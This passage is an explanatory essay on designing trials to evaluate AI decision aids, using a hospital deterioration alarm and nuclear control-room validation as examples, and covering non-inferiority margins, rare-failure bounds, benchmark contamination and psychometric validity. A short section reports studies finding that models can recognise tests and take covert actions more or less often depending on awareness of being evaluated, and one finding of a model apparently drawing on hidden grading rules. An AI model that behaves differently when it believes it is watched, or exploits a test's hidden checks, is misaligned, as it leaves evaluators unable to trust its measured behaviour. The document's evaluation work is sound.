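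Asking participants for a first judgment is probably the most serious case, because the reliance measures depend on it. A nurse on the ward usually sees the percentage before forming an opinion. Of the eight pilots given only recommendations, three set them aside to think for themselves, and the only two who thought of the traffic were among those three. If forming an independent view protects people from bad advice, a test that requires one will make the aid look safer than it is in ordinary use. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first judgment.

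A hospital can check for this by asking a random half of the nurses for a judgment before they see the percentage, and showing the other half the chart and percentage together. Suppose the first group decides correctly in 60% of the cases where the alarm is wrong, and the second in 40%. The hospital should then expect a rate closer to 40% on the ward, unless nurses there also record their own view before the percentage appears.

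## Designing the comparison and setting the standard for passing

A score for nurses using the alarm means little without a comparison and a standard for passing. Testers should choose both before the trial, because anyone who has seen the results can usually find a comparison that makes the aid look good.

### What to compare the aid with

Suppose a hospital's nurses now check the chart and add up a paper warning score, and they call a doctor in time for 78% of deteriorating patients. With the chart alone they would do so for 70%, and with the alarm for 80%. The alarm adds 10 percentage points compared with no aid but only 2 compared with current practice. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 10 points even though the hospital would gain only 2. If a rival alarm reaches 83%, the hospital should probably buy that one instead.

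The most important comparison for a purchase decision is usually with current practice. A group with no aid is still useful for measuring how the alarm changes nurses' judgment. Comparing two alarms shows which is better, but not whether both are harmful.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts standards from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering into 33 guidelines for trials that give only some participants access to AI. One is that the control group should have the same screen layout with the AI features turned off. If the alarm comes with a clearer display of vital signs, a trial without this control can't show whether the AI or the display helped. A hospital that has to buy the two together may not need to know which helped, but one that could buy the display alone for much less would.

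### Randomising nurses, charts or wards

The simplest trial assigns nurses at random to work with or without the alarm. Its weakness is that differences between nurses can hide the alarm's effect. If nurses' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, two groups of 20 will typically differ by about 3 points by chance (one standard error), which is more than the 2 points the hospital hopes to detect. Randomising within levels of experience reduces this chance difference.

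A crossed design reduces it much further. Each nurse judges some charts with the alarm and others without it, and each chart appears with the alarm for half the nurses and without it for the rest. An unusually good nurse then raises the scores both with and without the alarm, and an unusually hard chart lowers both.

The drawback is that nurses learn during the test. They get faster with practice, so testers should have half of them start with the alarm and half without it. This balances the effects of practice but not what nurses learn from the alarm itself. A nurse who has used it for an hour may have noticed that it responds to breathing rate, and may then watch breathing rate when working without it. This raises the unaided scores and makes the alarm look less useful than it is. Testers can check for this by comparing only the first half of each session, before anyone has switched, although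 differences between the two groups of nurses can then affect the result.

Neither design works well on a real ward, where nurses share patients and talk to each other. A nurse with the alarm will tell a colleague without it that the patient in bed 6 is at 40%. Testers can avoid this by randomising whole wards, but they then need many wards, because patients and staff on the same ward tend to have similar results.

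### When each crew can do only some of the scenarios

Nuclear testers usually have more scenarios than any crew has time for, so each crew does only some of them, which statisticians call an incomplete block design. O'Hara and colleagues warn that this can let a poorly designed system pass by accident. If a weak crew gets all the easy scenarios and a strong crew gets all the hard ones, both may succeed, even though the weak crew would have failed the hard scenarios.

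O'Hara and colleagues advise against assigning scenarios purely at random when there are only a few crews, because some crews could easily get a very different range of scenarios from others. They prefer to give each crew a similar range. For example, if there are four scenarios and each crew has time for three, four crews can each leave out a different one. Testers can still draw lots to decide which crew gets which set.

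The order of the scenarios matters too. A crew that forgot to check a gauge in one scenario will probably check it in the next. O'Hara and colleagues suggest a Latin square, in which every scenario appears once in each position:

| | Crew 1 | Crew 2 | Crew 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

No scenario always comes first in this square, but two of the three crews get scenario B straight after A, and none gets it straight after C. If A contains a clue to B, the square doesn't remove the clue's effect. Balancing both the position of each scenario and the scenario that precedes it takes all six possible orders, and so at least six crews.

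### People who know which group they are in

Nurses can see whether the screen shows a percentage, so testers can't hide from them whether they have the alarm. Nurses without it may work harder to prove that they don't need it, which hides its benefit, or become discouraged, which exaggerates it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) has the same limitation. In this randomised study, five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 research papers, some with an AI agent's help and some without. The researchers published detailed session logs so that others could check what participants did, which helps but doesn't remove the bias.

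Testers can at least keep the people who grade the decisions from knowing which group each participant was in, by removing every mention of the alarm from the records and shuffling them. O'Hara and Wachtel recommend also keeping the staff who run the sessions unaware where possible, because they may unintentionally give participants cues. For instance, a tester who plays the doctor on the phone might sound more willing to come when the nurse has the alarm.

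People in the control group may use AI anyway. A nurse without the alarm could type a patient's readings into a free chatbot on their phone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking what participants actually use, through logs or screen recordings, and keeping the model version fixed during the trial. The main analysis should compare the groups as the testers assigned them, whatever participants did, which is called an intention-to-treat analysis. Dropping nurses who ignored the alarm would bias the comparison, because the alarm group would keep only those inclined to use it while the control group would still include everyone.

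Leakage makes the groups more alike, so under this analysis a benefit is harder to show, but a test for no harm is easier to pass. Suppose the alarm really lowers correct decisions by 8 points. If control nurses see its output for 30% of their decisions, and nurses with the alarm ignore it for 30% of theirs, the difference between the groups shrinks to 3.2 points (8 × 0.4). A hospital that tolerates a loss of up to 5 points in correct decisions could then approve an alarm that lowers them by 8. When testers want to show that an aid does no harm, they should also report results for the nurses who followed the plan, and be suspicious if the two analyses disagree.

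### What a trial entitles testers to conclude

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out what researchers may and may not conclude under each of four kinds of validity, and adds a fifth heading for openness. For a trial of the ward alarm, this comes to the following:

| Heading | What a sound trial supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The scores reflect decision quality as the testers defined it | Whether the alarm caused any change, and whether another reasonable definition would give the same result |
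| Internal validity | Giving nurses this version of the alarm caused the difference during the trial | Why it worked, whether the effect lasts, and whether it would occur elsewhere |
| External validity | The result probably holds for the kinds of nurse, ward and alarm version that the trial sampled | Children's wards, later versions, or anything else outside the sample |
| Statistical conclusion validity | The size of the difference, with a stated uncertainty | Whether the difference matters to patients; a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference |
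| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Other people can check the analysis and repeat the trial | Whether the conclusion is right, since researchers can document a bad trial perfectly |

Strength in one part of an evaluation's design doesn't make up for weakness in another. A trial with 5,000 nurses and flawless randomisation provides no evidence about decision quality if it measured only how quickly they clicked.

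The same guidelines suggest writing the conclusion as one specific sentence, like the original claim, but adding the size of the effect and the period. A conclusion might read, "Among night nurses on this hospital's general wards, access to version 3 of the alarm raised the share of timely calls by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 11), compared with the paper score, over three months." Nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines leads to better trials, but most come from fields that have used them for decades.

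### Unacceptable until shown otherwise

A statistical test starts from an assumption, the null hypothesis, and keeps it unless the data are strong enough to reject it. O'Hara and Wachtel's null hypothesis is that the control room's performance is unacceptable, so the designers have to prove otherwise. Testers make a Type 1 error if they approve a bad design because it did well by luck, and a Type 2 error if they reject a good one because the evidence was too weak.

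Few participants and noisy measurements make it hard to reject any null hypothesis. If testers assume that a design is acceptable and look for significant evidence of harm, a poor test lets the design through, which gives its designers a reason to run as small a trial as they can. Testers can avoid this by assuming that the design is unacceptable, so that a poor test leaves it unapproved.

A finding of "no significant effect" is weak reassurance when it comes from very few people, as in some studies of whether AI could help people make biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several earlier studies, including one with 15 teams that found no significant benefit from AI and one by Anthropic with 8 participants that found no evidence of a benefit. A pilot with five people in each group was too small to settle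 the matter. Even if all five people with AI had failed, the true success rate could still have been as high as 45% (the upper 95% bound).

To show that an aid is not meaningfully worse than current practice, testers can use what medical researchers call a non-inferiority test. Let *d* be the share of correct decisions with the aid minus the share without it, and let *M* be the largest loss the hospital would accept. The hypotheses are

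null hypothesis: d ≤ −M (the aid is unacceptably worse)

alternative: d > −M (any loss is smaller than the margin)

The aid passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for *d* lies above −M. To show that the aid is better, the interval has to lie above zero. These three imaginary trials use a margin of 5 points and assume that all decisions are independent:

| Decisions per group | Correct without aid | Correct with aid | Difference (95% interval) | If "no significant harm" is a pass | Non-inferiority test |
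|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 70% | −10 points (−29 to +9) | Pass | Fail |
| 2,000 | 80% | 79% | −1 point (−3.5 to +1.5) | Pass | Pass |
| 10,000 | 80% | 78% | −2 points (−3.1 to −0.9) | Fail | Pass |

The first decision aid may be terrible, but it passes under the lenient rule because its trial was tiny. The third is a little worse than current practice, and the hospital has to decide whether that is tolerable, perhaps because the aid saves nurses an hour a shift. The margin should reflect that decision, so testers need to set it in advance and justify it by the harm involved. A smaller margin requires a larger trial. If the aid is as good as current practice, a trial needs about 1,000 independent decisions per group to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points, and about 6,300 with a margin of 2.

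A stricter significance threshold can also make a harmful aid more likely to pass, if passing only requires that the trial find no significant harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims about what AI causes. This is sensible for claims of benefit, but it makes harm harder to detect. In a trial with 30 nurses per group and an aid that lowers their scores by 0.4 standard deviations, a test for harm would miss the effect about two-thirds of the time at 0.05 and about nine times in ten at 0.005.

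In the proceedings of a Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) workshop, *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), O'Hara reports an objection to the nuclear approach by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, that rejecting a good system also harms users by denying them something that might have made them safer. If the ward alarm would save lives, some patients will die unnecessarily during each month of further testing. That is a good reason to run larger trials and to set a margin that reflects what patients stand to gain, but a poor reason to reverse the burden of proof, since a hospital that approves an aid because the trial was too small to find a problem still doesn't know whether the aid is good.

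### Four ways to set the pass mark

O'Hara and colleagues describe four sources for a pass criterion. They expect most evaluations to need a mixture, because no single source suits every measure.

| Source | Example for the ward alarm | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering requirement | Nurses call a doctor within 15 minutes of the first warning sign | Analysis gives a firm limit, such as the time operators have before a reactor becomes unsafe | Workload and awareness rarely have a firm limit |
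| Benchmark system | Nurses do no worse than with the paper score | No firm limit exists, but an existing system has a good record | Testers have to measure both systems in similar conditions |
| Norms from many evaluations | Nurses' workload ratings fall in the usual range for hospital equipment | Many evaluations have used the same scale, as aerospace engineers have with NASA's workload questionnaire | Somebody has to collect the norms first, and what is usual may not be safe |
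| Expert judgment | Senior nurses decide whether handovers are clear enough | The quality is hard to count and nothing else is available | Experts may disagree, or adjust the standard to suit the result |

New systems often have no obvious benchmark. *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System* (Leitner and Miller, 2022) describes work on the third reactor at Olkiluoto in Finland, which has a fully digital control system. A new reactor has no earlier control room of its own to compare with. O'Hara's review for the NEA workshop found that even when a plant is only modernising, testers struggle to say when the old and new designs are similar enough to compare and how large a difference should worry them.

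A benchmark can also drift. If each new alarm is allowed to be up to 5 percentage points worse than the one it replaces, three replacements could take nurses from 80% correct to 65% without any alarm failing its test. Keeping the original paper score as the benchmark or adding a fixed minimum prevents this.

O'Hara and colleagues warn against judging only the average, because every run needs to stay within the safe limits. Ten nurses might call a doctor after 11 minutes on average, within a 15-minute limit, even though one of them took 25.

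Testers also have to decide how to combine several criteria. If a good alarm has a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria, it has only a 35% chance of meeting them all. Gyrd Skraaning of the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway, told the same workshop that checking off criteria is only a first step. He compares the final judgment to a court case, in which people weigh complex evidence without a formula. This approach is realistic, but it makes it easy for a team that wants to approve a product to explain away a failure. A reasonable compromise is to name in advance the two or three results that would rule the alarm out, and to use judgment for the rest.

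### What a clean record proves about rare failures

Suppose nurses using the alarm make 300 independent decisions in a trial and none is dangerous. The true rate of dangerous decisions could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 300 is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

If an aid makes no dangerous decisions in a trial, the upper 95% bound on its rate of dangerous decisions is about 3 divided by the number of decisions tested, a shortcut known as the rule of three. A perfect score in 300 decisions is therefore compatible with a rate of one dangerous decision in every 100. On a ward where nurses make 100 such decisions a day, that would average one dangerous decision a day.

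The rule assumes independent decisions. If 30 nurses each judged 10 cases, the 300 decisions are not independent, because a nurse who misunderstands the alarm will probably make the same mistake repeatedly. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

where *m* is the number of decisions per nurse and *r* is the correlation between one nurse's decisions. With 10 decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 300 decisions are worth about 158 independent ones (300/1.9), and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9% (3/158).

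The effective sample shrinks further if all 30 nurses judged the same 10 cases, as they often do in a crossed design, because decisions about the same case also resemble one another. If that correlation is also 0.1, it adds 29 × 0.1 to the design effect, which becomes 4.8. The effective sample falls to about 63 and the bound rises to 4.8%. Testers limited to 300 decisions should therefore use many different cases and many nurses.

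A trial with no dangerous decisions can't be used to estimate the correlation, since every decision has the same result. Testers have to take a value from earlier studies or try several. If decisions by the same nurse had a correlation of 0.3, and decisions on the same case had none, the bound would be 3.7%. Small correlations also matter when groups are large. In a trial that randomises wards of 100 patients, a correlation of 0.02 gives a design effect of about 3.

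Suppose a vendor says that nurses with its alarm make a dangerous decision only once in 100,000. To support this directly, the vendor would need 300,000 independent decisions without a dangerous one. With a design effect of 1.9, it would need 570,000, or 57,000 nurses judging 10 cases each. One dangerous decision in the trial would raise the 300,000 to about 474,000. No hospital will run such a trial, so anyone who makes this claim is relying on something besides a test of nurses.

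Testers could instead break the failure into steps and test the rare step directly. The ward alarm misses an emergency in 4 of every 1,000 patients. Testers could show each of 300 nurses one such missed emergency, using a different patient each time. If every nurse noticed the danger, the chance that a nurse would miss one would be at most about 1%, and the chance that both the alarm and the nurse would miss an emergency would be at most about 4 in 100,000 patients (0.004 × 0.01).

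The calculation assumes that the staged cases are as hard to notice as real ones and that the alarm's miss rate is accurate. Multiplying that rate by nurses' miss rate on ordinary emergencies would be wrong, because nurses may tend to miss the same emergencies the alarm does. The calculation also leaves out other failures, such as a nurse ignoring a correct alert. In practice, some of the 300 nurses would probably miss the danger, which would be a more useful finding than the bound.

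### Whether trials are too slow and too expensive

Critics can reasonably object that few organisations have the resources for such trials and that the model may be obsolete before the results appear. The trial of medical chatbots by Bean, Payne and colleagues appeared 16 months after they finished collecting data, by which time OpenAI had retired the version they tested. Nuclear trials are especially hard to staff because crews are always needed elsewhere. Nathan Lau of Virginia Tech, in a white paper for the same NEA workshop, writes that simulator studies typically need more than ten data points per condition to detect a medium-sized effect, and more to show that two designs are equivalent. Even ten is optimistic unless each crew serves as its own control, since two separate groups would normally need about 64 each.

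A hospital buying an alarm needs a formal test because it has to make a go or no-go decision. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers who study how AI helps people with laboratory work should aim for a rich description of what changes, not for statistical power, but one reason it gives is that nobody currently uses such studies to make a single go or no-go decision. Watching six nurses closely may well reveal why they misread the percentage, and would be an excellent pilot, but it can't show that such misreadings are rare.

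Lau suggests that the principles behind the two kinds of error still apply when the usual statistics are impractical, and that testers can focus their effort where measurement is least reliable. If experts agree closely when they rate crews in familiar emergencies, testers need only a few runs of those and can do more runs of unfamiliar ones. Lau also proposes research on single-case designs, in which testers study one crew intensively and use it as its own comparison.

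*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions from interviews with 16 people who have experience of such trials, including shared libraries of standard tasks and evaluation systems that track versions. Much of a trial's cost lies in writing cases, checking reference answers and training graders. A hospital that keeps the cases, answers and graders can test the next version of an aid for much less, though it still has to recruit nurses, and those who have seen the cases can't take part again.

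Starting with cheap tests also saves money, because it eliminates poor versions before the expensive trial. O'Hara reports that some nuclear designers already validate a control room at several points during its development.

A hospital has some control over whether its evaluation goes out of date. It can require the vendor to keep the tested version running until a new one has passed, as the guidelines require within a trial. The hospital then has to wait for improvements, and it needs security fixes that leave the model unchanged. If the vendor insists on updating the model whenever it likes, the hospital's evidence is about a version it no longer uses, and how much of that evidence still applies depends on how much the versions differ.

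When an adequate trial isn't feasible, the hospital can give the alarm a smaller role. A record of 300 decisions without an error might justify adding the alarm to nurses' normal rounds, but not cutting the rounds.

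## Where validity concepts made for testing people fit AI badly

Psychologists developed their methods to judge tests that people take. They estimate reliability from how people's scores vary, and investigate constructs by checking how answers to different questions correlate. These methods rely on assumptions that are roughly true of people but often false of AI systems. A trial of the ward alarm involves both nurses and an AI system, so a method may suit the nurses but not the alarm, or suit each separately but not the two together.

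### The case against using human tests on AI

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) take the strictest position in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. They argue that an intelligence or personality score for a language model can be as meaningless as a heart rate of zero measured on a robot arm, because psychologists calibrated those tests on people.

A medical licensing exam can leave out skills such as noticing that a patient looks grey, because medical graduates have usually learned them along with the facts. Even an intelligent language model can learn the facts without those skills, so the same score supports a much narrower conclusion about the model.

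Comparisons between models and people can also be too easy to pass. In one large sample, people's average scores on a 1-to-5 personality questionnaire ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. Some questions are reverse-scored, so a model that gives the same answer to every question will also score near the middle and appear to have a human personality.

Sühr and colleagues accept benchmarks as a way to rank models, but they object to treating the scores as measures of human traits and want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI. Their objection applies when a vendor cites a product's exam results as evidence of clinical judgment. It doesn't apply to most claims about the ward alarm, because the hospital needs the alarm to flag the right patients, not to have a human trait. Nor does it apply to tests of the nurses, since a workload questionnaire designed for people still suits people who use AI.

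### A known population of test takers

Psychologists calibrate a test for a particular group by estimating how well each question works in a sample of that group. For this personality questionnaire, the group is English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89.

Nobody has established what the AI equivalent of a human test population is. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 language models, but many were based on a few originals. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the available models change much faster than human populations.

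Some researchers treat a single model as a population and its repeated answers as members of that population. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns against analysing such answers as if they came from independent test takers. A thousand answers from one model can show precisely how that model responds to a prompt, but they provide no evidence about other models.

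A hospital often doesn't need to define a population of AI systems. If its claim is about one version of one alarm, it needs to sample only nurses and patients, and it has lists of both. The difficulty of defining a population of AI systems returns when someone wants to generalise from version 3 of the alarm to version 4, or from one vendor's alarms to another's.

### A trait that is stable over time

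Personality changes slowly. Lin (2027) reports in *From Prompts to Constructs* that people who take a personality questionnaire twice, eight weeks apart, get scores that correlate at 0.76 to 0.84. A language model with its randomness set to zero can be far more consistent, giving nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, but an update can suddenly change its answers. Lin concludes that evidence of reliability applies only to the version tested.

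Trivial changes in wording can also have large effects. In a study that Lin describes, researchers relabelled the options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the models' preferences reversed. A tester who used only one set of labels would have found stable preferences that came partly from the labels.

Testers can solve much of this problem by keeping the version and settings constant and trying several equivalent forms of each case. For the ward alarm, those forms might include temperatures rounded to whole degrees or the same readings in a different order. But Lin points out that the settings that give the most repeatable answers may be the least like those in ordinary use, so testers should use the settings the hospital will use.

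### Questions that the test taker has not seen

A teacher would discard the result of a pupil who had seen the exam paper beforehand. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers, a problem that researchers call contamination.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct test for it. The researchers gave four base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants) a benchmark question and let them keep writing after they had answered. Some went on to reproduce other questions from the same test, complete with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, made by the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in one programming benchmark, including a spelling mistake in the original. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question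 as wrong:

| Model | Original average | Average with leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The second column doesn't estimate ability, because a model could have answered some of the leaked questions without having seen them, and may have memorised others that it didn't write out. But two models lost less than 2 points, so a high score doesn't require heavy leakage.

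The same researchers found signs that a finished model, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, had learned some of the marking rules for a set of computer tasks. While solving 9 of the 63 tasks, it mentioned rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 task for its predecessor. An AI judge made these counts from one attempt per task, so they are rough.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, are more reassuring about rankings. They compared models' answers to original questions and to paraphrases, since a model that memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrases, while one that has the skill should do about equally well on both. To check the method, they applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After they adjusted for the difficulty of the paraphrases, these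 models scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the originals, while models trained only on legitimate data showed almost no difference.

Ranking 47 public models by paraphrased questions instead of the originals moved no model more than three places, and the rank correlation was 0.997. Most of these models are from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation, so newer ones may differ. The two papers are still compatible. If every model was trained on a similar share of the questions, all the scores rise and the order stays the same, but a model trained on far more of the questions can move ahead of the others.

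A hospital that uses a pass mark needs accurate scores, even if the ranking is stable. If contamination adds 10 points to every product's score, the best product may still rank first, but some products that should fail will pass.

Paraphrasing test questions solves only part of the problem. Xiao and Cheng found that it missed models trained on the paraphrases themselves, and they could detect those models only with newly written questions. For a hospital, a better source of new questions is its own patients' charts from after the model's training ended.

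The ward alarm's test results can be inflated if the same patients appear in the training and test data, much as another model's can be if it has memorised a benchmark from the internet. Suppose a test includes 100 emergencies, 50 of them in patients whose earlier stays the vendor used for training. If the alarm catches 45 of those and 35 of the other 50, its sensitivity is 80% in the test but 70% for new patients. Testers can prevent this by dividing the data by patient instead of by hospital stay.

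### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises earlier findings that leading models, when asked, can distinguish records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above chance.

It is less clear how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. One study found that making models more or less aware of a test changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested in models' written reasoning changed how often the models took covert actions. Similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of reasoning models whose parameters are public. The concern is therefore stronger for tests of whether an AI agent will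 follow rules than for tests of whether a diagnosis is right.

A chatbot that advises nurses might recognise that it is being tested, unlike an alarm that calculates a percentage from vital signs. Testers can reduce this risk by running the chatbot on real requests as they arrive, without showing nurses its answers. Nurses in a trial always know they are in one, which is probably the larger problem for most tests of decision aids.

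### Questions that mean the same to everyone

Two groups' scores are comparable only if a given score means the same thing in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and Sühr and colleagues give William Meredith's definition from 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the underlying attribute, y is a particular level of it, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. People with the same level of the attribute should have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. A contaminated question breaks this rule, because it is easier for a model that has seen it than for an equally able model that hasn't.

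A simple model of one question shows what can differ between groups:

X = α + λξ + ε

The loading λ is how strongly the answer depends on the attribute, α is the score when the attribute is zero, and ε is random error. Sühr and colleagues examined the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4, a 2023 model. With standardised scores, the square of the loading is the share of variation that the attribute explains, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in people's answers but only about 6% in the model's. This analysis doesn't support using the statement to compare GPT-4's personality with a person's, though it treats repeated runs of one model as a population, which Sühr and colleagues admit is disputable.

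To compare average scores between groups, testers need both λ and α to be equal across the groups, a condition called scalar invariance. A similar requirement applies to questions with a few ordered answers. Lin's workflow requires scalar invariance before comparing people's averages with a model's, and Lin notes that comparisons between versions of a model may need it too.

The same problem can arise between two groups of nurses. Suppose each nurse rates concern about a patient from 0 to 10. Nurses without the alarm might write 5 for a patient whose risk they would put at 30%, while nurses who see "30%" on the screen might write 3 to match it. Both groups would be equally worried, but a tester would report that the alarm had lowered concern by 2 points. This could have contributed to the shifts in the Ohio State experiment, where participants rated concern on such a scale while seeing a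 percentage. Testers can make this error less likely by describing points on the scale in words, such as "I would call a doctor now", or by recording whether the nurse makes the call.

### A trait that explains why answers correlate

Psychologists usually ask several questions about a trait. If people who score high on one tend to score high on the others, the trait may explain why. The factor model expresses this as

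x = Lf + e

where x is a list of one test taker's scores, f is a shorter list of underlying traits (factors), L is a table of loadings showing how strongly each score depends on each factor, and e is the error in each score. If two mathematics tests load on the same factor and a geography test doesn't, the mathematics tests have something in common that isn't just general ability.

Kearns fitted this model to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that covers tasks from logic to sarcasm. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation the scores shared. A psychologist might call such a factor general intelligence in people, but in the language models it partly reflected size, which accounted for 47% of the differences between them on this factor.

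The best argument for formal models is that they can expose such a problem and help correct it. Kearns built a model in which size affects the factors directly, and converted the scores to a scale that allows for accuracy levelling off near random guessing and near 100%. Three main factors then replaced the large one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They roughly correspond to simple counting and parsing, judgments that need a feel for language, and keeping track of several steps.

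The evidence that adding size improved the model is mixed:

- Converting the scores without adding size had already produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%).
- Adding size improved two measures that balance fit against complexity, but made the overall fit slightly worse.
- Kearns's model predicted scores on sets of questions held back from the fitting with an average squared error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a rival method, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.64).

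Kearns also does not claim that the factors cause the scores. Factor models are a promising way to summarise results from thousands of AI systems, but they offer little to a hospital testing one alarm. The hospital could still use them to analyse several measures of judgment across a few hundred nurses.

Answers can also fit a factor model well even if the trait doesn't exist. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave four older models a questionnaire about how useful and easy to use they found Amazon's product recommendations, and whether they would shop there again. The answers generally met the usual standards for a valid questionnaire, which is the best evidence in this debate that methods for testing people transfer to AI. But the models' answers varied so little that the researchers had to start each questionnaire with a random answer. The models may just have reproduced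 the correlations in people's answers, since none of them had ever shopped there.

Classical methods can still improve an AI test. Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026), in *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment*, revised 54 questions that an AI judge uses to grade other models on nine qualities. At first, the answers about two of the qualities were almost unrelated to one another. After the revisions, internal consistency for all nine ranged from 0.77 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. They also found that the judge had been wrongly marking models down for not using tools they didn't have. However, the judge's answers may be consistent only because they all reflect one general impression of the model being graded.

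### Redefining constructs for machines

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin proposes computational analogues as a compromise between rejecting human constructs and borrowing them unchanged. An analogue keeps a construct's role in a theory but does not assume that it works in a model as it does in people. An analogue of anxiety, for instance, might be a pattern of uncertain wording, negative language and hesitation, with no claim that the model feels threatened.

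The best argument for designing tests specifically for machines is that they sometimes work where human questionnaires fail. Lin describes a study that tested how models associate 5,000 neutral words with positive or negative feelings. The scores had a correlation above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote, whereas models' answers to personality questionnaires often don't match their behaviour.

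Decision aids could benefit from the same approach. A good nurse recognises when a judgment is uncertain. The equivalent for the ward alarm could be that patients it gives a 30% risk need emergency care about 30% of the time, and that it shows no percentage when the readings are too old. Testers can check both from records without asking whether the alarm "knows" anything. The main danger is that if a vendor calls these properties self-awareness, buyers may expect the alarm to recognise problems that nobody tested it on.

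### Whether validity carries over unchanged

Salaudeen and colleagues start from the widely held view that validity depends on the claim a score is used to support. This view applies to AI as well as people, since it makes sense to ask whether a test covers what is claimed about either a nurse or an alarm. They see the main problem as a growing gap between tests and claims. Early AI researchers usually tested a system on data like its training data, and claimed little more than that it did well on such data. Developers now use narrow tests to support claims about general reasoning.

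This is persuasive about the logic of validity, and it is compatible with a ban on human tests. Salaudeen also co-wrote *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. But the evidence gathered on people doesn't carry over to AI. A familiar pattern of factor loadings supports a claim about people because psychologists have studied what such patterns predict in people. A similar claim about AI needs new evidence.

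Borsboom and colleagues, who consider validity a property of the test itself, proposed a stricter definition in 2004. A test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. Psychological attributes can take much longer to establish. Sühr and colleagues give the example of working memory, which researchers proposed in 1974 and then spent decades distinguishing from short-term memory.

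Joint performance probably doesn't meet this standard. Suppose an excellent nurse with a poor alarm and an average nurse with an excellent alarm each judge 85 of 100 charts correctly. The pairs have the same score, but no shared quality produced it. If both alarms failed one night, the excellent nurse would probably still do well and the average nurse would not. A nuclear crew that has trained together for years might have a real collective skill, but that is harder to argue for a nurse and an alarm that the hospital installed last month.

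Joint performance fits better into what psychologists call a formative model, in which the measurements make up the construct instead of resulting from it:

η = τ + γ₁y₁ + γ₂y₂ + … + δ

Here η is joint performance, the y values are measurements such as timely calls and needless calls, the γ values are their weights, τ is a constant, and δ is whatever the measurements leave out. The measurements don't have to correlate, so low internal consistency is not a fault. But the weights are part of the definition of joint performance, so a hospital that gives needless calls more weight is measuring something different.

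A hospital can also avoid the issue by making claims only about a rate, such as how often its nurses call a doctor in time when they use this alarm. For a narrower attribute, testers can look for the causal link that Borsboom requires. For example, they could teach a random half of the nurses to check the age of each reading, then see whether that half scores higher on a test of spotting outdated readings. Causal checks are easier on the alarm itself, because testers can change one reading and run the same case again.

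### When the person and the machine both change

Psychologists usually treat practice as a nuisance, because someone who remembers the questions gets a better score without having more of the trait being tested. But a hospital using a decision aid, such as an alarm, needs to know how practice affects its use. Nurses learn how the alarm behaves and may learn to ignore it. They can also change the alarm, for instance if their complaints about false alerts persuade the hospital to raise the threshold.

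Suppose a hospital alarm correctly flags 16 of every 1,000 patients in its first month, and nurses act on 90% of those alerts, so about 14 patients get help. Six months later, an updated alarm correctly flags 18 of every 1,000, but nurses have become used to false alerts and act on only 60% of the correct ones, so about 11 patients get help. A test of the alarm alone would show an improvement, and a test of the nurses' medical knowledge would show no change, although the alarm and nurses together now help fewer patients.

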